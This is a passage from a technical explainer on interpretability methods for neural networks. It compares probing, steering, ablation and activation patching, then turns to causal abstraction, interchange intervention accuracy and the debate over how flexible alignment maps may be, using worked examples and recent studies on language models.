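The probe gives the second coordinate a large weight, although that coordinate alone contains no information about number. The coordinate is useful because it correlates with the noise in the first one. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first cancels most of that noise, much as a second microphone can cancel the hum in a recording.

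The AUROC depends on the separation $d'$, which is the distance between the class averages divided by the standard deviation within a class. Along $(1, -0.9)$, the averages differ by 1 and the variance is $1 + 0.81 - 1.62 = 0.19$, so $d' = 1/\sqrt{0.19} \approx 2.29$. Along the mean difference $(1, 0)$, $d'$ is 1. Since $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probe scores about 0.95 and the mean difference about 0.76.

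Steering along the probe's direction subtracts 0.9 from the second coordinate for every unit it adds to the first, even though the second coordinate's average is the same for singular and plural subjects. If later layers use the second coordinate for something else, steering will change that too. If they ignore it, much of the steering is wasted, because a steering vector of length 1 moves the first coordinate by only 0.74. Steering also moves the two coordinates in opposite directions when they normally move together, so it produces activations that ordinary prompts rarely would.

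Ablation has a similar problem. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves 45% of the class difference in the first coordinate, so a new probe would still reach an AUROC of about 0.63. Projecting out the new probe's direction as well would leave nothing, removing even the second coordinate, which had no class difference. Projecting out the mean difference instead removes all the linear information about number in one step and leaves the second coordinate intact. Mean projection, one of the two methods tested in the 2025 replication, uses this idea. The class difference left after projecting out a probe's direction also helps explain how removing a single property from BERT could remove almost every dimension.

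### Probing and steering in three language models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this separation occurs in real models. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all trained to follow instructions, and two concepts, the truthfulness of an answer and the sentiment of a review. For each model and concept they computed a family of directions:

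$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

When $\lambda$ is small, the direction corrects strongly for the noise within each class, as the best probe did above, and as $\lambda$ grows, it turns towards the mean difference. In the two-dimensional case, $\lambda = 1$ gives $(1, -0.45)$, whose slope is halfway between those of the best probe and the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension within a class.

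A fair comparison of steering directions must control for strength, because a stronger intervention changes more of the model's behavior overall. One study measured how much each intervention changed the model's next-word probabilities on 200 neutral sentences, then compared the directions at strengths where this side effect was equal.

Probing worked best close to $\lambda = \tau$, where its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, much nearer the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

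Most of this can be explained by assuming that only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference affects behaviour. The cosine between the probe's direction and the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed the probe's direction to be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the mean difference. For truthfulness in Qwen, the predicted effect was 0.33 times that of the mean difference, and the measured effect was 0.25 times. The prediction was less accurate for Gemma, at 0.33 times compared with a measured 0.64.

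Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, for a total of 60 combinations of depth, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions did, under a rule fixed beforehand that allowed the two ranges to overlap. In 55, the ranges did not overlap. The one combination that failed the rule was truthfulness in an early layer of Llama, where adding the mean difference had almost no effect anyway.

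These 60 combinations come from three models and two concepts, so they are far from independent. The study covers single directions computed by formula, not probes trained by gradient descent, and it equalises side effects only on neutral text. It also measures shifts in preference, which don't necessarily change a model's answer.

The location of the best steering direction was less stable than the separation. For sentiment, an intermediate direction at first steered 27 to 56% better than the mean difference. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the same text, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

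If a probe finds a concept but steering along the probe's weights has no effect, the model may still use the concept, and the weights may just be a poor direction for steering. Repeating the test with the mean difference takes little extra work. An effect would not establish that the model ordinarily relies on that direction, as the plural feature in Pythia-70M showed.

### When ablation misses a component that the network uses

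Self-repair, in which other heads take over part of an ablated head's work, makes it harder to interpret an ablation that has little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and backup heads do some of this copying when researchers ablate a name mover.

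Whether the repair hides the component's effect depends on the measure used. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the log ratio between "Mary" and "John", and backup heads compensate for 70% of the loss when it is ablated, as in the measurement cited earlier. Ablation then lowers the log ratio by only 0.6. If the ratio falls from 3.0 to 2.4, a researcher who records it sees a small effect, but one who counts correct answers sees none because the model still strongly prefers "Mary".

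Some components make the correct answer less likely, so ablating them improves performance. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones may therefore match the full model's score while leaving out much of the mechanism. They regard this problem as unsolved.

Both problems make an ablation with no effect weaker evidence than one with a large, specific effect, so a simple ranking of methods is too coarse. They don't make a probe better evidence that the model uses the information it finds. Possible remedies are to ablate the suspected backups together with the original component or to run the patch in the opposite direction.

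### Restoring and corrupting a component

A patch can copy activations in either direction between a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted one, which does not. Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, which tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They use "noising" for copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

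In this example circuit, components A and B feed a component C, which determines the output. A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted prompt. The table shows the value of C after patching A alone.

| Circuit | Corrupt A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 0 AND 1 = 0, so the behaviour breaks | 1 AND 0 = 0, so nothing changes |
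| C = A OR B | 0 OR 1 = 1, so nothing changes | 1 OR 0 = 1, so the behaviour returns |

Patching B gives the same results, and patching C works in every case. In the AND circuit, a team that only corrupts components finds all three, while a team that only restores them finds only C. In the OR circuit, the results are reversed. The two teams would publish different circuits for the same network, even if neither made an experimental error. Both would have used interventions, so ranking interventions above correlations would not help decide which circuit to trust.

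Running both patches helps explain why their results disagree. If a component is necessary but not sufficient, it probably works together with another. If it is sufficient but not necessary, another component can probably replace it.

Restoring a late component can also make earlier ones look irrelevant. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting each part in turn shows that the model needs both word vectors, the head and the neuron. Restoring one part at a time recovers "Prize" only when that part is the neuron, because its value in the clean run already reflects the words and the head. A paper could correctly call the neuron "sufficient", even though the neuron normally depends on the other parts.

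Restoration scores can also mislead when they are based on a log ratio. On "The key to the cabinet", the agreement gap for Pythia-1b would be about −3.48, strongly favouring "is". A patch that scrambled the model's preferences would move the gap towards 0, which is halfway to +3.48, so the damage could pass for 50% restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the probability of each answer separately. Checking whether the gap crosses zero also helps, because indiscriminate damage would not normally make it do so. The head in layer 13 passes this second check, since patching it reversed the sign of the gap.

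### Interventions that contradict one another

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that locating a fact in a model does not predict whether editing it will succeed. To find where a model stores the location of the Colosseum, for example, researchers added random noise to the word vectors in "The Colosseum is in" until the model stopped answering "Rome". They then restored one activation at a time to see which brought the answer back. The layers found this way are not necessarily the best ones to edit to change the model's answer, although that had seemed a natural assumption.

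Both procedures are interventions, but they estimate different quantities. Restoring an activation tests whether it is enough to recover one answer after a particular kind of damage, while editing changes the weights and so affects every later prompt. The restoration test is also sensitive to its settings. According to work that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the model may recover the right answer without any restoration if the noise is slightly lower.

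Steering and ablation can disagree even when they use the same kind of direction. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for the directions in Qwen3.5-2B that best separate Chinese from English text. On Chinese prompts, about 89% of the characters in the model's ordinary output were Chinese. Steering towards English worked across the middle layers, cutting the Chinese share to 0.3% at layer 18 of 24. Ablating the direction in early or middle layers left the share at 89%. Ablation had a large effect only at the final layer, where the share fell to about 18%.

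A plausible explanation is that later layers can compensate for ablation more easily than for steering. Srivastav's ablation sets the language coordinate to its average over both languages, which removes the signal for Chinese without adding one for English. Later layers can still recover the language from other dimensions or from the Chinese words earlier in the prompt, unless the ablation is at the final layer. Steering, however, adds a strong signal for the other language. If this is right, the middle layers can influence the choice of language without being the only place that carries it. The evidence comes from small models, and in Llama-3.2-1B, random pushes of the same size also caused some drift between languages in late layers.

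How much of an activation a researcher changes also matters. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, studied a transformer with 25.7 million parameters that answers questions about cause and effect. In some problems the data show a correlation that misrepresents the true effect, and the model's answers follow the correlation. Xun ran the model again with the misleading evidence blanked out and transplanted the resulting activations into the original run. At the best site, the transplant produced 89% of the change in behaviour caused by blanking the evidence.

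Xun then computed the average difference between the two runs and added it as a single direction at the same site. The model's pull towards the misleading answer fell from 0.38 to 0.31 at half strength and 0.26 at full strength, still far above the target of 0.08 set in advance. The transplant and the steering used different scores and different sets of problems, so their results do not directly conflict. But a researcher who had tried only the added direction could easily have concluded that the site had little influence. A transplant replaces all the values at the chosen positions, including token-specific details that a single averaged direction cannot represent.

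### Erasing a direction lowers accuracy, but adding it corrects nothing

Liu's own experiments used multiple-choice medical questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question ten times, writing out its reasoning. If it got a question right in at least six attempts, Liu labeled its wrong answers to that question "overthinking", without claiming to know their cause. A probe found a reliable but weak signal, distinguishing overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common class.

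Liu next took the direction from the average overthinking activation to the average correct one. If the model's errors depended on where its activations lay along this direction, steering the activations towards the correct side should fix some errors. Liu tried 29 versions of steering, varying the layer, strength and type of direction, on up to 1,273 test questions. None reliably improved accuracy, and a typical version lowered it by 0.2 percentage points. The steering was strong enough to change between 38 and 56% of the answers in the runs that Liu examined in full, but it seems to have replaced right answers with wrong ones at least as often as the reverse.

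Erasing the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, with 177 answers going from right to wrong and 131 from wrong to right. Erasing ten random directions individually raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average. The usual reading of this ablation result is that the model uses the direction, whereas the usual reading of the steering result is that the direction gives no control over the errors it identifies.

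Both readings can be true, because the direction contains more than what it is labeled as. Liu found that about 88% of it aligned with a general difference between correct and incorrect answers, which is shared with other kinds of error. Erasing the direction may remove something the model needs to answer at all. Adding a constant amount of it does not supply whatever step the reasoning missed on a particular question. Liu cannot tell whether erasing the direction has its effect because of this overlap or because correct reasoning depends on the direction itself.

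The erasure result is also the less secure of the two. The method is called LEACE in the abstract, but according to a footnote, Liu projected out the mean difference and did not test the full LEACE method. A variant that corrected for variation within each class lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. A small nonlinear network trained to adjust the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so the failure applies to fixed linear steering and may not extend to every intervention.

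### What each combination of results supports

Interpreting a failed probe takes as much care as interpreting a failed ablation. When a linear probe performs at chance, it can show only that the model cannot use linearly encoded information about the property, but Elazar and colleagues treat a probe's chance performance as showing that the model cannot use the property in any form.

The table below applies only if each intervention had a larger effect than a random change of the same size. Otherwise, the effect may come from general damage to the network and supports no claim about the concept. The entries apply only to the site and kind of prompt tested, since ablation effects can change with the data. The intervention must also have worked through the network's ordinary computation, which patching a learned subspace does not guarantee.

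| Probe | Intervention | What the results support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Corrupting breaks the behaviour and restoring recovers it | The network uses information at this site | Whether that information is the concept or something correlated with it |
| Succeeds | Corrupting breaks the behaviour but restoring does not recover it | The site is necessary, probably together with others | Which other components it works with |
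| Succeeds | Restoring recovers the behaviour but corrupting does not break it | The site can produce the behaviour, and probably has a substitute | How much the network ordinarily relies on it |
| Succeeds | Ablation has no effect, and a new probe still succeeds | The ablation was incomplete | Whether the network uses the concept |
| Succeeds | Ablation has no effect, and a new probe fails | The behaviour does not require the linear information at this site | Use at other sites, in nonlinear form, or masked by self-repair |
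| Succeeds | Steering along the probe's direction has no effect | The probe's direction is a poor lever | Whether the mean difference or a full patch would work |
| Succeeds | Ablation lowers performance, but steering does not improve it | The network needs something that lies along the direction | Whether that is the labelled concept |
| Fails | Patching changes the behaviour | The site carries information that affects the output | Whether the probe was too simple, or the patch changed something else |
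| Fails | Patching and ablation have no effect | These tests found no sign of the concept here | Whether the network uses it elsewhere or in another form |

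## Putting probes and patches in one causal model

The two teams studying layer 8 measured different quantities, but both could write down the same small causal model, in which the subject's number determines a value stored at layer 8 and that value determines the verb form. The model predicts what happens when someone changes the stored value, so both teams can test it. If the predictions hold, the model is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory for neural networks and proposes it as a common language for interpretability methods.

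### Two models and a translation between them

In this theory, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule for computing its value from the others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are the individual numbers in its activations and whose rules are the operations its weights define. This is the low-level model, $\mathcal{L}$. The high-level model, $\mathcal{H}$, is a proposed algorithm with a few variables that a person can name, such as the prompt, the subject's grammatical number, and the verb.

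Comparing the two takes a pair of translations. The first, $\tau$, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, so that a certain activation counts as "plural". The second, $\omega$, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm, so that overwriting the activation counts as setting the number to "plural". The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

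$$\tau(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

where "Solve" stands for all the values a model has after it runs. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and runs the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place.

In practice, a researcher builds the translations from an alignment. The alignment gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and a function that maps the group's values to the variable's values. Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment can be broken down into three kinds of simplification: dropping some low-level variables, merging others into one, and merging values that the algorithm treats as the same.

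The researcher still has to decide which activations count as "plural". Interchange interventions, the patches described earlier, make this easy because every patched-in activation comes from a real input. The activation from "The keys to the cabinet" gets the value that the algorithm computes for that prompt. If two prompts produce the same activation but the algorithm gives them different values, no alignment exists at that site. Causal abstraction therefore requires that the value be decodable from the activation by some function, linear or not. A successful probe shows that a site meets this requirement, but a failed linear probe does not rule the site out.

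A complete check is possible only in tiny cases. In one example from Geiger and colleagues, each input is two pairs of shapes drawn from three kinds, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They set the weights by hand so that four neurons represent whether the first pair matches and four others represent whether the second pair does. The 81 possible inputs give 81² = 6,561 combinations for patching one variable and 81³ = 531,441 for patching both. The network gives the same answer as the algorithm on all of them.

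For a language model, researchers sample instead. They draw pairs of inputs, a base $b_n$ on which the network runs and a source $s_n$ that supplies the patched value, and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{L}(b_n;\, Z \leftarrow Z(s_n)) = \mathcal{H}(b_n;\, V \leftarrow V(s_n))\big]$$

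Here $V$ is the high-level variable, $Z$ is the part of the network aligned with it, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source are always the same input, the patch changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy.

### A network that adds three digits

Suppose a network receives three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and outputs their sum. It stores two numbers, $a_1 = x + y$ and $a_2 = y + z$, at one site in the middle. Probes for both sums succeed perfectly there. Later layers also receive $x$, $z$ and the total $T = x + y + z$ by other routes.

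Four versions of this network could differ only in what the output layer reads. The first computes $a_1 + z$, the second computes $a_2 + x$, the third copies $T$, and the fourth averages $a_1 + z$ and $a_2 + x$. All four give the correct output on every input and have identical activations at the site, so neither a probe at that site nor a test of their ordinary behaviour can distinguish them.

Two algorithms could explain them. One stores $S = x + y$ and outputs $S + z$, while the other stores $S = y + z$ and outputs $x + S$. If the base input is (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 7), patching the site replaces the stored pair (3, 5) with (9, 12). The first algorithm then predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12, and the second predicts 1 + 12 = 13.

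| What the output layer reads | Output after the patch | IIA for "stores x+y" | IIA for "stores y+z" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1 + z$ | 12 | 100% | 6.7% |
| $a_2 + x$ | 13 | 6.7% | 100% |
| $T$ | 6 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| The average of $a_1 + z$ and $a_2 + x$ | 12.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The IIA figures assume that all digits are equally likely. A wrong algorithm scores 6.7% because some pairs of inputs happen to produce the same prediction. With the source (4, 5, 6), for instance, the algorithms predict 9 + 3 and 1 + 11, which are both 12. The two agree whenever $x$ and $z$ change by the same amount between base and source, and for random digits the chance of this is

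$$\frac{10^2 + 2(9^2 + 8^2 + \dots + 1^2)}{100^2} = 0.067$$

A study that happened to use many such pairs would give both algorithms high scores and settle nothing.

The last two rows have the same IIA scores, although one network ignores the site and the other depends on it completely. A low IIA is evidence against a particular algorithm at a particular site, but only weak evidence that the network ignores the site. The outputs themselves (6 and 12.5) are more informative, and so is patching one number at a time. Replacing $a_1$ alone changes the averaging network's output from 6 to 9 and leaves the output of the network that copies $T$ at 6.

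### Learning where a variable is stored

In the digit network each sum has a coordinate to itself. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in storing several variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace that holds the variable. Let $R$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The patch replaces the part of the base activation that lies in their span with the same part of the source activation:

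$$h' = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

Everything perpendicular to the subspace keeps its value from the base run. The search then adjusts $R$ by gradient descent, with the network's own weights frozen, to minimise

$$\mathcal{J}(R) = -\sum_{n} \log p\big(y_n^{*} \mid b_n, h'_n\big), \qquad y_n^{*} = \mathcal{H}(b_n;\, V \leftarrow V(s_n))$$

The target $y_n^{*}$ is the answer the algorithm gives after the change. For the pair (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7), the target is 12 under the hypothesis that the network stores $x + y$, and 13 under the hypothesis that it stores $y + z$. Neither hypothesis gives 6 or 16, the true sums of the two inputs. The researcher fixes $k$ beforehand, runs one search for each hypothesis, and compares the two IIA scores on pairs that neither search used.

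Geiger and colleagues report that when a network learns the shapes task from data, inspecting its weights does not reveal whether it compares the pairs one at a time, but DAS finds a rotation under which it does. Because DAS searches for a rotation that produces the outputs the hypothesis predicts, it may find one that works through a pathway the network does not ordinarily use. The patched activations therefore need a separate check.

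### The other methods in the same terms

Geiger and colleagues agree that a successful probe does not guarantee a causal role, but they describe how to turn a linear probe into a causal hypothesis. The probe's weight matrix $W$ divides activation space into its row space, the directions that affect the probe's output, and its null space, the directions that do not. Perpendicular directions spanning both spaces give new coordinates for the activations without losing information. If the high-level model has a variable for the concept, that variable should be aligned with the row-space coordinates.

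The first team can therefore test its own probe. With a single weight vector $w$, the patch is

$$h' = h_b + \frac{w \cdot (h_s - h_b)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

and the team would check whether patching from "The keys to the cabinet" into "The key to the cabinet" produces "are". In the digit network, the probe for $x + y$ reads only $a_1$. Patching along it gives 12 in the version that reads $a_1 + z$ and leaves the version that reads $a_2 + x$ at 6, so two equally accurate probes can now have different scores.

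A low score may only mean that the probe's direction is a poor choice for patching. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a patch along the probe's weights would transfer, on average, only 55% of the singular-plural difference in the coordinate that matters. Running DAS at the same site is a fairer test of whether the network uses grammatical number there.

A sparse autoencoder also supplies new coordinates, the strengths of its dictionary features. The translation would be exact if the decoder reconstructed every activation perfectly. It never does, so Geiger and colleagues class the translation as approximate. The features are also not linked to the variables of an algorithm, so a second step has to choose which of them represent number. One way is to train a probe that can use only a few features. Another is differential binary masking, which uses interventions to learn which features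 to swap.

Ablation corresponds to a simpler high-level model, with an input, an output and a switch that is on when the researcher ablates the component. This model does not represent the concept or its possible values. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation can help show whether a network uses a concept, but does not show how. In the digit example, setting the site to zero would ruin the sums in three of the four versions, but the fall in accuracy would not show which of the stored numbers each version used.

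Concept erasure uses the same three variables and adds a prediction of the damage. If a researcher erases "dog" from a model that captions images, captions for images of dogs should become inaccurate and other captions should not change. This standard is stricter than requiring only a drop in performance. The second team would have to say in advance how the model should choose verbs without access to grammatical number, and show that the model's other predictions had not changed.

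In steering, $\omega$ translates added directions instead of swapped activations. Geiger and colleagues argue that if interchange interventions work, the researcher can control the network, but that control does not show that interchange interventions would work. Suppose an activation has the same value on every possible input. Patching it never changes anything, because the source and base values are always the same, yet pushing it to a new value might change the output a great deal. They conclude that an analysis without interchange interventions may reveal how to control a network's reasoning, but not how the network reasons.

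### Scoring different methods on one hypothesis

A researcher can treat a probe's row space, a handful of dictionary features, a DAS subspace and a group of neurons as hypotheses about where the same variable is stored, and score them all on the same pairs of inputs. For instance, when a probe finds a concept for which the dictionary has no good feature, the researcher can compare their IIA scores using statistical tools for comparing success rates.

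Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, partly to make such comparisons. One of its two tracks tests methods that locate the variables of a given algorithm in language models. DAS performed best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. DAS's lead is unsurprising, since it trains on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores. The comparison between features and neurons is more informative, because neither is built with a particular algorithm in mind. It suggests that if DAS and a dictionary disagree about where a known variable sits, the dictionary's answer deserves less weight. The ranking is little help to a researcher with no algorithm to propose, because DAS needs one to train on.

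In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) suggest a different common form, which extends the encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder to other methods. Each method encodes an activation as features, the researcher edits the strengths of those features, and the method decodes the result back into an activation. The methods include probes and "lenses", which translate an activation in the middle of a model into words from its vocabulary. To compare methods, the researchers edit a feature and check whether the model's text changes as intended and stays coherent. Lenses outperformed sparse autoencoders and probes on simple edits, but editing features often made the text less coherent than prompting for the same change.

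This framework needs no high-level algorithm, so it is easier to apply to open-ended text. But the edited strengths may be ones that no input produces, and in that case a successful edit supports the same kind of conclusion as steering. The two frameworks can therefore rank a probe and a dictionary differently without either ranking being wrong.

Causal abstraction leaves several choices to the researcher. Geiger and colleagues' general definition of approximate abstraction leaves open how to measure the similarity of two results, which interventions to sample, and how to summarise the scores. They defend this flexibility by arguing that the right measure of faithfulness depends on the use, and that a safety application might need a perfect match on some inputs but tolerate errors on others. The researcher also has to propose the algorithm, and more than one may fit. How flexible the alignment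 map may be has caused the most trouble.

### Any network can be mapped to any algorithm

DAS uses only rotations and reflections of the activation space. The theory does not require this. Geiger and colleagues worry that assuming linear representations is too restrictive, and they allow any translation that can be reversed without loss. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom empties the definition. If the alignment map can be any reversible function within each layer, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

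1. The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At every layer, for each possible output, some activation would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm a place, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
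5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer meets the second assumption with probability 1 if its weights and activations are exact real numbers. They acknowledge that the third assumption can fail in theory, but cite evidence that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

The proof works through the network layer by layer. Because each layer's activation identifies the input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute every variable of the algorithm from that activation, give each variable its own coordinate, and keep the remaining information in the other coordinates. When the researcher patches a variable, the map has to turn the altered coordinates back into an activation. By the third assumption, some activation leads to the output the algorithm gives after the same patch, and the proof defines the map to return that activation.

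The digit network shows the trick on a small scale. Take the version that copies the total, and patch the whole layer, which holds $(a_1, a_2, T)$. Define the map

$$\phi(a_1, a_2, T) = (a_1,\; a_2,\; T - a_1)$$

The map $\phi$ is reversible, and its third coordinate equals $z$. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the layer holds (3, 5, 6), which $\phi$ turns into (3, 5, 3). Patching the first coordinate with 9 from the source gives (9, 5, 3). Reversing $\phi$ adds the first coordinate to the third, which makes $T = 12$. The network copies this to its output, as the algorithm that stores $x + y$ predicts.

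The same happens for every pair of digits, so the IIA for "stores $x + y$" rises from 6.7% to 100% even though the network still reads only $T$. The alignment map does the addition that the algorithm locates in the network. Using $T - a_2$ instead would give 13 and a perfect score for the rival algorithm.

### Perfect scores on untrained language models

Because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing flexibility. The simplest selected individual neurons, the next were rotations, and the most flexible were reversible neural networks of various sizes. Their main test on language models used prompts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana".

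The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABBA, as in this prompt, or ABAB. It answers with the first name if the order is ABBA and the second if it is ABAB. If the researcher patches in the value from an ABAB sentence, the answer should change from "Juana" to "Kristi". Of the four Pythia models, which had 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task.

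With the most flexible maps, IIA reached 100% in untrained versions of all four models. Their weights were random, so they had not learned any procedure for choosing between the names. The untrained models also violate the fifth assumption, so the proof does not cover this result. The trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models aligned less well than their untrained versions, possibly because small models lose some of the variety in their activations late in training.

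The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, so its scores would not have shown when the model learned the task. Linear maps approached perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their IIA followed the model's accuracy fairly closely.

A smaller experiment used the task from the shapes example, with lists of numbers instead of shapes. Flexible maps reached more than 80% IIA on an untrained network, compared with 50% for guessing. In the trained network, IIA with linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the two comparisons were stored mainly in the earlier layers. With flexible maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. A finding about where a network stores a variable can therefore depend on which maps are allowed.

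For one algorithm, which copies the first item to an inner variable and does everything else in a single step, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training data from 1.28 million interventions to 1,000, a flexible map matched more than 99% of them, but with the full set it never matched more than 55%. They suspect that their maps were too small to represent the function that the proof describes. Failing to find an alignment therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks the algorithm, but it does show that the theorem's perfect maps can be impractical to find.

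### Restricting the maps to linear ones

The most direct reply is to require simple alignment maps, and Sutter and colleagues accept that the problem does not arise if the maps must be linear. In their experiments, as in DAS, "linear" means that the map is an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation or reflection. This narrower definition matters because the map that made the wrong algorithm appear to fit the digit network was also linear in the ordinary sense.

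An orthogonal map cannot do the same. To produce 12, the patch would have to add the whole change in $a_1$ to $T$ and ignore the changes in $a_2$ and in $T$ itself, so the third row of $P = RR^{\top}$ would have to be (1, 0, 0). But for any matrix of this form,

$$P_{33} = P_{31}^2 + P_{32}^2 + P_{33}^2$$

and the required row would make this 0 = 1. An orthogonal map can move information between coordinates only by rotating them together, which leaves far less room for the map to do the algorithm's work.

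The restriction to linear maps is difficult to justify. Linear maps are appropriate if networks store concepts in linear subspaces, but an analysis restricted to linear maps assumes that they do. Some findings count against the simplest form of this assumption. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models arranged the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A rotation can still isolate the plane in which a circle lies, so these cases do not rule out linear subspaces of several dimensions. However, other studies that Sutter and colleagues cite report features that are not linear even in this looser sense.

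Linear IIA rose along with the Pythia model's accuracy, which fits the intuition that linear maps measure something real. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes reached a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task themselves.

Researchers who study probes had the same argument some years earlier, about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it. The control tasks described above came out of that debate, and at least one group has since adapted them to causal abstraction. The comparison with an untrained network, also described above, applies to alignment maps too.

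### Testing the map on new inputs

A second reply is that a map which had found the network's real variable should generalise to new inputs. The map in the proof relies on perfect information about the network and its inputs, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting.

In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely different names for training and testing. For the untrained network, even the complex maps no longer produced an alignment that worked. For the trained network, the nonlinear map still aligned perfectly and the linear one reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained network from the untrained one without restricting the maps to linear ones, which testing on new sentences alone had not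 done.

This is the study's most encouraging result for causal abstraction, but it comes from one task, one algorithm and one model size. It also shows that "held-out data" is too vague a standard, since the perfect scores on untrained models were also on held-out sentences. The researcher has to decide what should differ between training and testing, because a map that works on new names might fail on new sentence structures. Whether IIA can predict if a network will answer correctly on new inputs is a separate question.

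### What makes a mapping admissible

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the problem to an older one in the philosophy of mind. Early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if someone can map its states to the states of the computation so that the transitions match. "Triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers replied that the system must also divide into parts whose causal relations mirror the structure of the computation. The paper makes Chalmers's requirement more exact by requiring the mapping to preserve the effects of interventions.

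One of their own examples shows that more than one description can meet the requirement. A circuit with four binary inputs computes whether the first two are equal ($B_1$) and whether the last two are equal ($B_2$), then outputs 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. A second circuit also computes whether the first two are equal ($D_1$), but it computes the final answer ($D_2$) directly from all four inputs and copies it to the output, so nothing reads $D_1$. Yet if $B_1$ is defined as $D_1$, and $B_2$ as "$D_1$ and $D_2$ agree", the second circuit translates into the first without loss, and the translation preserves the effects of interventions. As in the digit network, the translation turns a variable that nothing reads into a cause of the output.

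No orthogonal map could make this translation, because whether two bits agree is not a linear function of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask which mappings should be admissible, and warn that looser standards may lead to too many claims about what a system represents. They argue that such questions are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction, rather than settled by definition. On this view, a mapping deserves trust to the extent that it helps predict cases beyond those used to find it.

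The theorem still holds after these replies. With unrestricted maps, the definition of causal abstraction is too easy to satisfy, and each reply adds a condition that the definition lacks. Linearity is easy to enforce but rests on an assumption about how networks store information. Requiring generalisation is better justified, and the experiment with new names shows that it can expose an empty alignment, but no one has specified how different the new inputs must be.

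The objection means that an IIA score of 95% from a flexible map may be weaker evidence than a score of 80% from a rotation. The two are hard to compare until someone has run both kinds of map on an untrained copy of the network and on inputs with unfamiliar content.

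## Checking that an intervention leaves the network in a state it normally reaches

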